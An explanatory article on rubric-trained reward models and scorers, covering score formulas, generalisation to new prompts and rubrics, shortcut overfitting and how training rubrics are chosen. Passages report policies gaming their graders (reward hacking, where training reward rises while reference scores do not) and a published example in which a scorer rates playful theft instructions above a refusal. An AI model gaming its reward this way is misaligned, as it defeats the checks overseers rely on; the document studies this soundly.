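# How rubric-trained reward models generalise across tasks and domains, and why they overfit

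## What a rubric-trained scorer is and what it means for one to generalise

A rubric is a written set of criteria for grading a piece of work. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays, and developers of large language models now use them to grade what their models write. A rubric-trained scorer is a language model trained to reproduce scores given under rubrics. It can then grade answers on its own or supply the reward signal for training another model. Both uses involve questions, answers and criteria that were not in its training data. The scorer generalises if its scores still follow the rubric in these new cases.

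### From criteria to a score

The data that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) released with *Rubrics as Rewards* include a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 50-year-old man in the first four hours of treatment. He weighs 65 kg and his blood is dangerously acidic, with a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. In the reference answer, the full correction is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the recommended dose is only about 150 mEq because a rapid correction can do harm.

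Suppose a model replies that the deficit indicates severe acidosis and calls for caution, that the formula gives 780 mEq, and that the doctor should start with half of this, 390 mEq, since overcorrection is risky. (The reply is invented; the criteria below are four of the seven in the data, shortened.)

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 | yes |
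| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | no |
| Explains that a partial correction comes first, to avoid overcorrection | 4 | yes |
| Notes that the base deficit means severe acidosis and calls for caution | 2 | yes |

The reply earns 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 of 16 points, or 0.69. In general, if criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 when response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets that criterion and 0 when it does not, the score is

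$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The division puts a prompt with seven criteria and a prompt with twenty on the same scale from 0 to 1.

The score also depends on the weights. With equal weights, the same four verdicts give 3/4 = 0.75. In their own training runs, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numbers with category weights (1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one), which give 2.0/3.0 = 0.67. Under any of these schemes, a reply that recommends more than twice the reference dose keeps at least two thirds of the marks, even though the instructions for writing these rubrics define an essential item as one whose absence makes the response invalid. A plain weighted sum cannot enforce that definition, but some later designs let one failed criterion veto the whole score, according to the survey *The Rules of the Game* (2026).

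Criteria that describe faults also need care. The full rubric for this question has one, with weight −1, for failing to mention the risks of overcorrection. If that −1 were added to the formula with the four criteria above, a faultless reply would score 16/15. Gunjal and colleagues prevented this by phrasing faults as things to avoid and giving them a positive weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the negative weights but credit a response with $|w_j|$ for each fault it avoids, and divide by the sum of all the absolute weights. The reply above avoids the fault, so it would score (11 + 1)/17 = 0.71.

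Developers can also give one judge model the prompt, the response and all the criteria at once, rather than computing a weighted sum. The judge returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which the developers rescale to run from 0 to 1. This method requires no weight tuning, and in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues it trained slightly better models than the weighted sum did. However, the single rating doesn't show which criterion lowered the response's score.

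Rubric rewards spread in 2025 and 2026 because developers wanted to extend the gains from reinforcement learning to medicine, science and report writing. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. This had worked well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, but no program can do so in the other fields. The usual substitute for such a program was a reward model fitted to people's choices between two answers, which needs a great many comparisons and tends to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting. Readable criteria also let developers see why an answer scored as it did and change what the training rewards. Shan and Shao (2026) stress these two advantages in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

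### The scorer as a function

We can write a scorer as a function $s(x,y,r)$ of a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a rubric $r$. The scorer has to reproduce the scores of a person or model, called the score-giver. For student essays, *When Rubrics Change* (Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) describes each rubric $r$ as defining its own labelling function $f_r$, which assigns a level to every essay and which the scorer has to approximate. For numerical scores, training typically minimises the squared error, $(s(x,y,r)-f_r(x,y))^2$, averaged over the training examples. A scorer that writes its grade as text instead learns to make the correct grade the most likely next words.

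A scorer generalises if it stays close to $f_r(x,y)$ on combinations of $x$, $y$ and $r$ that were absent from its training data. A scorer can have low training error and still barely depend on $r$, so that in effect it computes some $s(x,y)$, a general impression of quality. The training data would not penalise this if good answers did well under every rubric in it.

### Four systems under similar names

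The bicarbonate example did not need a rubric-trained scorer. *Rubrics as Rewards* got its yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, a general OpenAI model that received the criteria in its prompt. A prompted judge like this has not been trained on a grading set, so it has none to overfit. Its errors come from the limits of its general ability, its existing biases and the wording of the prompt.

A rubric-trained scorer, in the strict sense, is a model whose weights were fitted to scores given under rubrics. *Prometheus* (2023), an early example, is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned (trained further, on specialised data) on feedback written for many different rubrics. Kumar and colleagues did the same on a smaller scale, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and 500 school essays, each graded from 0 to 4 under six rubrics for critical thinking.

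Two similar kinds of model are easy to confuse with rubric-trained scorers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct answer from pairs in which one was correct and the other incorrect. These judges learned from verdicts, not rubric scores, so they are good evidence of what happens when questions or answers change, but they provide no evidence about changes in criteria. ArmoRM, a reward model that *The Rules of the Game* describes, predicts a separate score for each of several quality dimensions. Those dimensions are fixed in the model's output, so a developer cannot add another just by typing it in.

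The third system is a reward model that writes a rubric before it judges, as Proxy-GRM and Rubric-ARM do. An inaccurate score may then come from a bad rubric or from bad grading.

A policy learns to produce answers that score well under a judge or scorer, and it does not have to grade anything itself. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies against prompted judges and compared the training reward with a reference score from three stronger models. When the training reward rises but the reference score does not, the policy has learned to exploit the grader's errors. People reasonably call this overfitting too, and Shan and Shao interpret it as overfitting to a single estimate of what the criteria should be. But the grader's weights are fixed here, so it is the policy that has overfitted to the grader. Finding that policies exploit GPT-4o-mini therefore does not show that scorers trained on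 rubric scores have the same weakness, though it is a reason to look for it in them.

### What can change between training and use

Five things can differ between the data a scorer learned from and the material it later grades.

The task can change a lot, from bicarbonate doses to tax advice, or only a little, from one set of medical questions to another. The responses can change while the questions stay the same, which happens whenever a new generation of models comes out. Singh and colleagues base their study on separating the two, with one distribution for questions and another for responses. The criteria can also change. Earlier research on automatic essay scoring mostly tested new essay topics under an unchanged rubric, whereas Kumar and colleagues withhold whole rubrics from training. The answer format can change too. A scorer that learned to place one response on a scale (pointwise)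 may have to choose the better of two (pairwise) or answer yes or no for each criterion (binary).

The last is the standard, meaning how strictly a grader applies the same words. It is the hardest to notice because the rubric on the page looks the same. Mahmoud and colleagues measured it by having several prompted judges apply identical criteria to identical responses, then comparing each verdict with the majority of the three-model panel. On science prompts, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel on about 24% of verdicts. It credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 19.8% of verdicts and was stricter than the panel in only 4.4%. For a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 31.0% and 1.5%. Such one-sided errors suggest a laxer standard, although careless checking would also produce them. In the training runs, the most common error by GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge was accepting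 a response that did only one of the two things a criterion asked for. In the bicarbonate case, a lax grader might credit a reply that quotes the formula but never applies it.

In practice, these changes happen together. A hospital that moves a scorer from exam questions to real patient messages changes the task, the responses and the criteria at once, and probably the standard too. If the scorer's accuracy were then low, the hospital could not tell from that one figure which change had caused the problem.

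### Overfitting and plain lack of ability

A scorer overfits when it relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicted the score in the training data but isn't what the rubric asks for. If the longer answers in the training set were usually the better ones, the scorer will rely heavily on length and misgrade concise answers from experts. A fall in accuracy on new material does not prove overfitting, because the new material may just be harder. A scorer that cannot do acid–base arithmetic will misgrade difficult bicarbonate answers whatever its training set looked like. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that many reward models get worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning shifts, but that list mixes the effects of shortcuts with those of harder material.

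The definitions in Singh and colleagues allow a partial separation. Write $A_{new}(J_{old})$ for the accuracy, on answers from newer models, of a judge trained on answers from older ones. The raw change in that judge's accuracy splits into two parts:

$$A_{new}(J_{old})-A_{old}(J_{old})=\big[A_{new}(J_{new})-A_{old}(J_{old})\big]-\big[A_{new}(J_{new})-A_{new}(J_{old})\big].$$

The first bracket compares two judges that each grade the kind of answer they trained on, so it mostly reflects how hard the material is. The second compares judges that differ only in their training data on the same test. For example, if a judge scores 70% on old answers and 60% on new ones, and a judge trained on new answers scores 64% on them, six of the ten lost points can be attributed to harder material and four to outdated training data.

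Even those four points are not all due to overfitting. Training on newer answers could remove a false cue, or it could teach the judge to recognise a kind of mistake that was missing from its earlier training. To show that the judge is using a shortcut, an experimenter has to change the cue and keep everything else the same, for example by making an answer longer without improving it.

### The measures

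Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the score-giver's. It is easy to interpret but also easy to inflate. If 60 of 100 essays deserve a 2, 20 deserve a 1 and 20 deserve a 3, a scorer that gives every essay a 2 is 60% accurate, even though it doesn't distinguish better essays from worse ones.

Macro F1 penalises this. For each grade, it combines precision $P$ (the share of essays given the grade that deserved it) and recall $R$ (the share of essays deserving the grade that got it) into $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, then averages over the grades with equal weight. In the example, $F_1$ is 2 × 0.6 × 1/1.6 = 0.75 for the grade of 2 and 0 for the other two grades, so macro F1 is 0.25. The gap was smaller for the Llama 3.1 model that Kumar and colleagues tested before any fine-tuning, which had an accuracy of 0.372 and a macro F1 of 0.222. The two measures can also rank scorers differently. When the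 team also trained its scorer to predict six general qualities of each essay, such as how explicit its claim is, accuracy rose from 0.470 to 0.495 in the setting with the most training labels, but macro F1 fell from 0.431 to 0.415.

Perfect agreement with human graders is not always a sensible target. Mahmoud and colleagues' three panel models reached a macro F1 of about 0.79 to 0.81 against human graders, which is roughly how well human graders agree with one another on comparable benchmarks.

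Pearson correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. It ignores whether the scores match. If the score-giver awards 1, 2 and 3 and the scorer awards 3, 4 and 5 to the same answers, the correlation is a perfect 1 and the accuracy is zero. Correlation therefore cannot reveal that a scorer is uniformly too lenient, as it may become when the standard changes. Correlation also depends on the test set, since very good and very bad answers are easier to rank than middling ones, so a result on one benchmark can be a poor predictor of the result on another. *Prometheus* reported a correlation of 0.897 between its 13-billion-parameter scorer and human graders on 45 rubrics. *Prometheus 2* (2024) reported that the same scorer reached at most 0.449 with human graders on a different benchmark, FLASK,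 where its own larger model reached 0.555.

Another problem with pairwise judges is that many favour whichever response comes first (or second) in the prompt. Singh and colleagues therefore use consistent accuracy. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the better response both times. If a judge is right in both orders on 60 pairs out of 100, right in one order on 30, and wrong in both on 10, its ordinary accuracy over the 200 verdicts is (120 + 30)/200 = 75%, and its consistent accuracy is 60%. A judge that always picks the first response gets 50% ordinary accuracy and zero consistent accuracy. Blind guessing gets about 25% consistent accuracy, so a score of 40% is well above chance, though it would be below chance for ordinary accuracy.

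## Splitting the data so that a failure to transfer shows

All of these measures depend on which examples the developer tests on. Developers usually set aside a random fifth of the graded responses, train on the rest and measure accuracy on that fifth. This catches a scorer that has memorised individual responses, but it catches little else. The test responses come from the same writers as the training responses, and the same score-giver graded them under the same rubrics, so a shortcut that worked in training will usually work in the test.

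### What a random split leaves unchanged

The 500 school essays that Kumar and colleagues used are a good example, because Peczuh, Lehman and colleagues had already tested a scorer on them in two ways in *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (2025). Seven graduate students graded the essays, one student per essay. There are six rubrics, two for each skill: information analysis, argument generation and logical reasoning. All use the same levels, from Not Applicable (0) through Emerging (2) to Exemplifying (4).

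The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these scores. On a random fifth of the essays, the best version reached a macro F1 of 0.489. The team then held out both rubrics for one skill, trained on the other four rubrics, and repeated this for each skill. Macro F1 fell to 0.392, and Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.606 to 0.422. Alpha measures agreement, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large misses more than small ones. Both tests cover all six rubrics, so harder criteria cannot explain the fall.

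The random split also gave the wrong answer to three practical questions:

- **Does the scorer need the rubric?** Without the descriptions of the five levels, alpha on the random split went from 0.606 to 0.599. On held-out rubrics, it dropped to nearly zero.
- **Should the scorer write a short justification before the grade?** This lowered alpha by about 0.02 on the random split and raised it by about 0.06 on held-out rubrics.
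- **Is fine-tuning better than prompting a stronger model?** The fine-tuned scorer beat GPT-5, prompted without examples, by 0.606 to 0.487 on the random split. On held-out rubrics it lost to GPT-5 by about 0.065.

The grade counts suggest why the rubric text seemed unnecessary. Under the rubric for evaluating evidence, the graders gave 363 of the 500 essays the same grade, Emerging. The fine-tuned scorer gave that grade almost every time and was 77% accurate. A lookup table that ignores the essay and returns the most common grade for each rubric would get 1,582 of the 3,000 scores right, or 53%, with a macro F1 of 0.36. The fine-tuned scorer's accuracy on the random split was 60%, so much of it could come from the rubric's name alone. This shortcut isn't available for a rubric that is missing from the training data, because there are no grades from which to learn the most common one.

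A careless random split is even weaker. Suppose a developer puts 80% of the 3,000 scores, rather than 80% of the essays, in the training set. Almost every test essay would then also appear in training, because the chance that all five of its scores on the other rubrics were left out is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

### A grid of held-out tests

A more informative test changes the responses, the rubrics or both on purpose. This gives six combinations.

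| | Rubrics used in training | New rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| **Responses used in training** | Measures only how well the scorer fits its training data. | Tests new criteria, but the scorer may rely on what it learned about these responses under other rubrics. |
| **New responses to familiar prompts** | The random split. Catches memorised responses. | Removes that help. Cues tied to the topic still work. |
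| **New prompts** | Catches cues tied to the topic. A scorer that learned one rubric by heart and ignores the text can still pass. | Closest to real use. A low score does not show whether the prompts or the rubrics caused it. |

A single cell is hard to interpret, so comparing neighbouring cells is more useful. Moving down a column changes the responses but keeps the same rubrics, and moving across a row changes the rubrics but keeps the same kind of response. A scorer that does well everywhere except in the bottom right-hand cell can handle either change but not both together.

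The grid holds the source of the scores, the kind of writer and the answer format fixed, so each needs a separate test. Judges can lose accuracy on answers from newer models, and one judge that passed its own test on unseen rubrics later failed in other formats.

### Unseen rubrics, with and without familiar essays

Kumar and colleagues filled in two cells of the right-hand column. They used 350 essays for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. As in the earlier study, they held out the two rubrics for one skill at a time, so each scorer trained on four rubrics. Pooling the three rounds gave 600 test scores. The scorer received the essay, the rubric's name and definition, and a description of each level, then wrote a justification and a grade. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had written the justifications for the training data after being given the human grade.

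The three settings differ in how much the scorer learns about the 100 test essays, but in none of them is it trained on scores under a held-out rubric. In the *No Labels* setting, the scorer trains on 1,400 human scores, which cover 350 essays under four rubrics, and the test essays are new to it. In the *Pseudo Labels* setting, that scorer grades the test essays under the same four rubrics, and a second scorer trains on both the human scores and these machine-made ones. In the *Gold Labels* setting, the scorer also trains on human scores for the test essays, again only under the four training rubrics.

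| System | What it learned about the test essays | Macro F1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no fine-tuning | nothing | 0.222 | 0.251 |
| Fine-tuned, No Labels | nothing | 0.353 | 0.346 |
| Fine-tuned, No Labels, also predicts traits | nothing | 0.403 | 0.363 |
| Fine-tuned, Pseudo Labels | machine scores under other rubrics | 0.376 | 0.368 |
| Fine-tuned, Gold Labels | human scores under other rubrics | 0.431 | 0.412 |
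| GPT-5-mini, prompted | nothing | 0.410 | 0.388 |
| GPT-5, prompted | nothing | 0.450 | 0.476 |

Training on four rubrics helped with the other two, raising macro F1 from 0.222 to 0.353 on essays that were also new. The scorer used the rubric text, since removing the descriptions of the levels lowered macro F1 to 0.220. Removing the justifications as well lowered it to 0.158, with an alpha of 0.019.

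However, the comparison with the untrained model somewhat overstates the gain from training, because the untrained model gave only a grade, whereas the fine-tuned one wrote a justification first. A fine-tuned version that gave only a grade reached 0.279, so the like-for-like gain is 0.057, not 0.131. Accuracy also hardly changed, from 0.372 to 0.399. Kumar and colleagues explain that the untrained model kept to a few common levels, and that training taught it to use the whole scale. This is useful, but part of what the model learned is how these particular graders spread their marks. That carries over to the held-out rubrics because the same people graded under them, using the same five level names.

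The gap between 0.353 and 0.431 shows how much worse the scorer does on unfamiliar essays. Seeing an essay under other rubrics probably helps because scores for the same piece of work tend to rise and fall together. *ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.785, in a set of German science answers, between how well an answer addressed the question and how well it used the relevant concepts. A scorer that has learned that an essay is strong can therefore predict its score fairly well under a new rubric, even if it has barely learned to apply that rubric.

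The experiment does not prove that this is what happened. The Gold Labels setting also adds 400 human scores to the training set, and the extra data might have helped even if it had come from other essays. A run with 100 other essays would separate the two explanations, but the study did not include one. The Pseudo Labels setting exposes the scorer to the test essays without adding any human scores. The gain there was only 0.023 and not statistically significant (p = 0.109), which suggests that exposure to the essays alone explains little.

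The relevant figure depends on how the scorer will be used. The Gold Labels setting applies to a school that writes a new rubric for essays it has already graded. If a school receives new essays every year, it is in the No Labels setting, and 0.431 would be too optimistic. The fine-tuned scorer also outperforms GPT-5-mini only in the Gold Labels setting. On new essays, even the version with traits scored slightly lower than GPT-5-mini (0.403 against 0.410).

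Those traits are six general qualities, such as having an explicit claim, that are meant to be useful under any rubric. The scorer learns to predict them along with the grade. GPT-4.1 supplied the trait labels by majority vote over three attempts, and no person checked them. The gain from 0.353 to 0.403 was significant (p = 0.006), but there is reason for caution because it came from the best of four ways of using the traits, two of which did worse than using none, and because alpha rose by only 0.017.

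The held-out rubrics also partly overlapped with the traits. One trait records whether the essay considers and responds to other viewpoints ("none", "mentioned" or "engaged"), and one rubric grades the use of counterarguments. When that rubric was held out, the scorer was still learning something very close to it. Kumar and colleagues chose traits that recur across the rubrics in this dataset, though they say that the traits do not directly mirror the rubrics, which is true of the wording. A rubric about humour or factual accuracy would be a harder test.

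The dataset is also small. Only 59 of the 3,000 human scores are at the Exemplifying level, so a typical test set would have about 12, and these determine a fifth of the macro F1. If the F1 for that level rose by 0.25, macro F1 would rise by 0.05, as much as the entire gain from traits. The significance tests resample the test results of only one trained scorer per round, so they do not measure how much the results would differ if the scorer were trained again.

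Finally, a scorer can be tested on new essays without being tested on new prompts. The essays come from a larger collection with 15 prompts. Peczuh and colleagues had no record of which essay answered which prompt, and Kumar and colleagues split the data by essay, so most test essays probably share a topic with some of the training essays. The result of 0.353 therefore belongs in the middle row of the grid, and a scorer might do worse if the topics were new too.

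### New prompts under unchanged criteria

The standard test for new essay prompts uses ASAP, a public collection of school essays on eight prompts. Researchers train on seven prompts, test on the eighth and repeat this for each prompt. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that the human graders put at level $i$ and the scorer at level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the scorer's grades were shuffled at random among the essays. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A miss by two levels counts four times as much as a miss by one.

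Progress on this test has been slow. *Towards Prompt Generalization* (Do, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports an average kappa of 0.597 for its new system, which also reads a grammar-corrected copy of each essay, compared with 0.536 for a system from 2020. The best earlier system scored 0.592, and the gap of 0.005 is well within the variation between training runs. Results also vary widely between prompts. The new system scored 0.665 on prompt 5 and 0.469 on prompt 7.

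Prompt 7 asks for a narrative, and the only other narrative prompt has just 723 essays, so a scorer tested on prompt 7 has learned mostly from arguments and from essays about a source text. *ICLE++* (2026) points out this mixing of genres in ASAP and offers a collection of only persuasive essays, where a new prompt changes the topic but not the genre. The low ASAP figures thus reflect changes in both topic and genre, and the change of topic may be the smaller problem. *Activations as Features* (2025) also suggests that a scorer needs little fitting to handle new prompts, since simple linear models did well on unseen prompts when given a language model's internal activations as input.

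A much larger test kept the genre fixed. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, after fine-tuning it on 480 essays from the TOEFL English test. Those essays answered two prompts, and the model's input included the full TOEFL rubric. The test set was 12,100 TOEFL essays on eight other prompts, which human raters had sorted into low, medium and high bands. The model was one band off on 2,685 essays and two bands off on 2. A two-band error counts four times as much as a one-band error, so the weighted errors sum to 2,685 + 2 × 4 = 2,693. Shuffled grades would give about 9,048, so kappa is 1 − 2,693/9,048 = 0.702.

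The result was stable across the eight prompts, ranging from 0.677 to 0.730. The scorer did not do meaningfully better on the two prompts closest in theme to the training prompts than on the other six (0.716 against 0.698). The difference would probably be larger if the scorer had learned cues tied to its two training topics.

The drop in accuracy on the new prompts is harder to measure. An earlier version of the scorer reached 0.828 on essays about its training prompts, but it used a half-point scale, so the two figures are not comparable. Gayed also cites a study by Liu, Lu and Qi, whose fine-tuned GPT models reached 0.81 on the same three bands after training on the same eight prompts. Those models had 3,192 training essays instead of 480, which alone could explain much of the gap.

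Stable results across prompts do not rule out every shortcut. Within each band, the scorer gave essays by German, French, Italian and Spanish speakers higher marks than essays by Japanese, Korean and Chinese speakers, by 0.21 to 0.33 points on the five-point scale. Of the essays that human raters had placed in the low band, it put 52% of those by the European group in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by the Asian group. This difference is not visible in the overall agreement rates, which were 76.5% for German speakers and 79.1% for Japanese speakers. The bands are wide, so the European essays may really have been better within each band. The scorer may also be reacting to features of style that the rubric does not mention. The public data contain only the bands, not the raters' exact scores, so they are not enough to determine the cause. Whatever the cause, a developer has to break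 the results down by group to see the pattern.

None of these tests can show whether a scorer would follow a different rubric. The TOEFL scorer received the same rubric with every essay, in training and in testing, so it could have learned the standard from the 480 scores without using the rubric's text.

### New questions that bring their own rubrics

In *ALICE*, prompts and rubrics change together because each question has its own description of each level. The dataset has 16,572 German school answers to 112 questions, mostly in science. Sun and colleagues held out 22 questions completely and also tested on new answers to the familiar questions. Their main scorer, built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, compares an answer with the description of each level and picks the best match.

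| What the scorer grades | Macro F1, familiar questions | Macro F1, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall correctness | 0.767 | 0.695 |
| Use of the relevant concepts | 0.710 | 0.578 |
| Reasoning skills | 0.718 | 0.650 |

The relative fall is smaller for correctness than for concepts, probably because every new question comes with a sample solution. A scorer can judge correctness fairly well by comparing the answer with that solution, but it has to rely more on the rubric to judge whether a student has used a concept properly.

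Sun and colleagues also trained a more conventional classifier on the same Llama model. It receives the rubric text too, but chooses from a fixed list of labels instead of matching the answer to a description. For concepts, the classifier did slightly better than the main scorer on familiar questions (0.720 against 0.710) but clearly worse on new ones (0.527 against 0.578), so a developer who tested only on familiar questions would have chosen the design that transfers less well.

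The test cannot separate the effect of a new question from that of a new rubric. The rubrics are also only partly new, since the same concept can appear in several questions. The harder test has 3,096 answers but only 22 questions, two of them in physics. Answers to the same question share its difficulty and its rubric, so a different draw of 22 questions could change the results considerably.

Holding out whole datasets is stricter still. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, trained scorers on three English collections of short answers and tested them on others, including one in Portuguese. Its scorer reads all the levels of a rubric in one pass, so its internal representation of each level depends on the levels before it. This can help within one dataset, where rubrics follow a common pattern, but it hurts on datasets with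 a different pattern. The team therefore blocked the connections between levels, so that each level's representation depends only on the question, the answer and that level's own description. This substantially improved results on the Portuguese data. On the English test data, scorers that match the answer to one level at a time remained competitive.

Even this test may understate the difficulty of a new rubric. Language models wrote the rubrics for the Portuguese data and for two of the three training collections, because the original datasets had none, and rubrics written by different teachers would probably vary more.

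## Choosing the training rubrics so that the scorer has to read them

A scorer can follow an unfamiliar rubric only if reading the rubrics helped it score answers correctly during training. Reading them helps very little when the same answers do well under every training rubric. Before training, a developer can estimate how much reading a given set of rubrics will help.

### How much error the rubric can remove

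Write $z=(x,y)$ for a prompt and a response, $r$ for the rubric and $t$ for the score. A scorer that ignores the rubric does best by predicting $E[t\mid z]$, the response's average score over the rubrics that accompany it in the data. Its expected squared error is $E[\mathrm{Var}(t\mid z)]$. A scorer that also uses the rubric can predict $E[t\mid z,r]$, with an error of $E[\mathrm{Var}(t\mid z,r)]$. By the law of total variance,

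$$\mathrm{Var}(t\mid z)=E[\mathrm{Var}(t\mid z,r)\mid z]+\mathrm{Var}(E[t\mid z,r]\mid z).$$

Averaging over all prompts and responses gives the difference between the two errors:

$$E[\mathrm{Var}(t\mid z)]-E[\mathrm{Var}(t\mid z,r)]=E\big[\mathrm{Var}(E[t\mid z,r]\mid z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the error that reading the rubric can remove. It is the variance of a response's expected score across the rubrics paired with it, averaged over all responses.

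If each prompt has one fixed rubric, each response has only one expected score, so the variance is zero. An ideal learner with unlimited data could work out what each prompt requires from the scores, without using the criteria.

Real scorers are limited, so a fixed rubric may still help them. The criteria for the bicarbonate question state the recommended dose, so a small model that cannot work out the dose can read it there. A zero therefore means that an ideal learner could ignore the rubric without increasing its training error, not that a real scorer will ignore it. But a scorer that has learned to use rubrics as answer keys may still be unable to judge the same answer by a different standard.

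### Rubrics that disagree about the same responses

In this constructed example, response A explains a calculation step by step and response B gives only the result. A scorer grades both under two rubrics on a scale from 1 to 5. The table arranges the same four scores (5, 4, 2 and 1) in three ways and shows how much of their variance each kind of information explains.

| Scores under rubrics 1 and 2 | Response alone | Rubric alone | Only both together |
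|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 4), B (2, 1) | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| A (5, 1), B (4, 2) | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| A (5, 1), B (2, 4) | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The four scores have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2.5. In the top row, a scorer that ignores the rubric predicts 4.5 for A and 1.5 for B. Each prediction is off by 0.5, a squared error of 0.25, so the scorer explains 90% of the variance. In the middle row, both responses average 3, so the same scorer predicts 3 for each and explains none of the variance.

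In the middle row, the scorer has to use the rubric but barely has to interpret it. Rubric 1 gives both responses higher scores than rubric 2 does, so a scorer that learns only this difference explains 90% of the variance without using the responses. In the bottom row, rubric 1 might reward showing the steps and rubric 2 might reward brevity, so the scorer has to work out how each rubric applies to each response.

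A developer should have each response graded under several rubrics that rank the responses differently. Adding a stricter version of an existing rubric does little.

Rubrics for the same task tend to resemble the top row. If scores under two rubrics have the same mean and variance and a correlation of $\rho$, each response's average score across the two explains $(1+\rho)/2$ of the total variance. That share would be 89% for the two criteria in the German science answers, which have a correlation of 0.785, and 50% for uncorrelated rubrics. A developer can grade a small sample under each candidate rubric and look for low or negative correlations before paying for the full set of scores.

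Even when the rubrics conflict, a scorer may be able to predict many of a rubric's scores from its name alone, as with the school essays. The formula cannot detect this shortcut, because it counts any use of $r$, including its use as a label.

Training on many rubrics makes this shortcut harder to learn, and so does rewording rubrics without changing their meaning. If "reward answers that show every step" and "full marks require visible working" always give an answer the same score, the exact wording carries no information. Small changes in wording that reverse the meaning also help. Replacing "reward" with "penalise" changes one word but should reverse the scores, so a scorer that recognises rubrics by their overall look will get these cases wrong. Perturbation tests can check whether the finished scorer handles both kinds of change.

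### Where three teams found their criteria

In 2025, three teams built scorers that were meant to accept any criteria. For *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) pooled 45 sources with over four million examples and selected 20,000 whose instructions and inputs were as varied as possible. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, wrote its reasoning and a score for each one. The team discarded the examples that DeepSeek-R1 scored wrongly, which left about 14,000. To make a smaller set of about 4,000, it also discarded those that a 4-billion-parameter model answered correctly in all five attempts. Fine-tuning on these sets produced scorers for pointwise, pairwise and binary formats.

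The rubrics are less varied than the sources. The pointwise examples have full rubrics with five described levels, which came from the original dataset or from GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model. For pairwise and binary examples, the team drew one of three fixed templates at random. One pairwise template defines its first label as "Response 1 is the preferred choice over Response 2." The pairwise templates name no criterion, and the only criterion in the binary ones is whether the answer is correct. Pairwise and binary examples make up about 84% of the 14,000-example set. Any more specific criterion, such as factual accuracy, is in the task instruction. The random choice of template therefore varies the wording of the labels but not of the criteria.

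For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles by hand, each a short statement of what to reward that works as a small rubric. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for a benchmark, RABench. For each pairing of a principle and a prompt, language models wrote responses that tried to follow the principle. Four strong models then scored and ranked the responses, and an algorithm merged their rankings into one. The team used about 4,000 such examples to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning. The model wrote several evaluations of each list of responses, and training reinforced those closest to the merged ranking.

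In one published example, the principle is to tease gently, and the user asks how to steal a PlayStation. The trained scorer gives an earnest refusal 1 out of 5, playful instructions for the theft 2, and a joke with a warning 5. A scorer judging only general quality would probably rate the refusal much higher.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took its principles from people's written comments on pairs of responses to 40,821 prompts, with up to three comments per response. For each comment, DeepSeek-V3 listed the principles mentioned, whether the response satisfied each one, and the words supporting that verdict. For example, a comment that some code works but has no inline explanations gives a "yes" for one principle and a "no" for another. The team kept a principle only if every other commenter on that response had raised a similar one. This cut 1.2 million extracted principles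 to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. In a check of 126 extractions, the majority of three people agreed with the model 88.9% of the time.

The final set has 1,414 distinct principles, and more than half are a single word, such as "clarity". The scorer, built on Llama 3.3 70B, receives a prompt, a response and a principle, and answers yes or no. Its score is $\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no})$, which reflects its confidence as well as its answer.

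### How often the grades conflict

None of these training sets relies on grading the same response under conflicting rubrics. Anugraha and colleagues pair each example with a single rubric. Their selection method also penalises examples that resemble those already chosen, so it would tend to remove some of the repeats if a source contained the same input under several instructions.

In the data from Yu and colleagues, each response is graded only under the principle it was written for, and the responses can reveal that principle. If most answers in a list tease the user, a scorer can guess, without reading the principle, that teasing earns marks. Grading the same list again under a principle that favours plain refusals would remove this cue. This would require more judging but no new responses.

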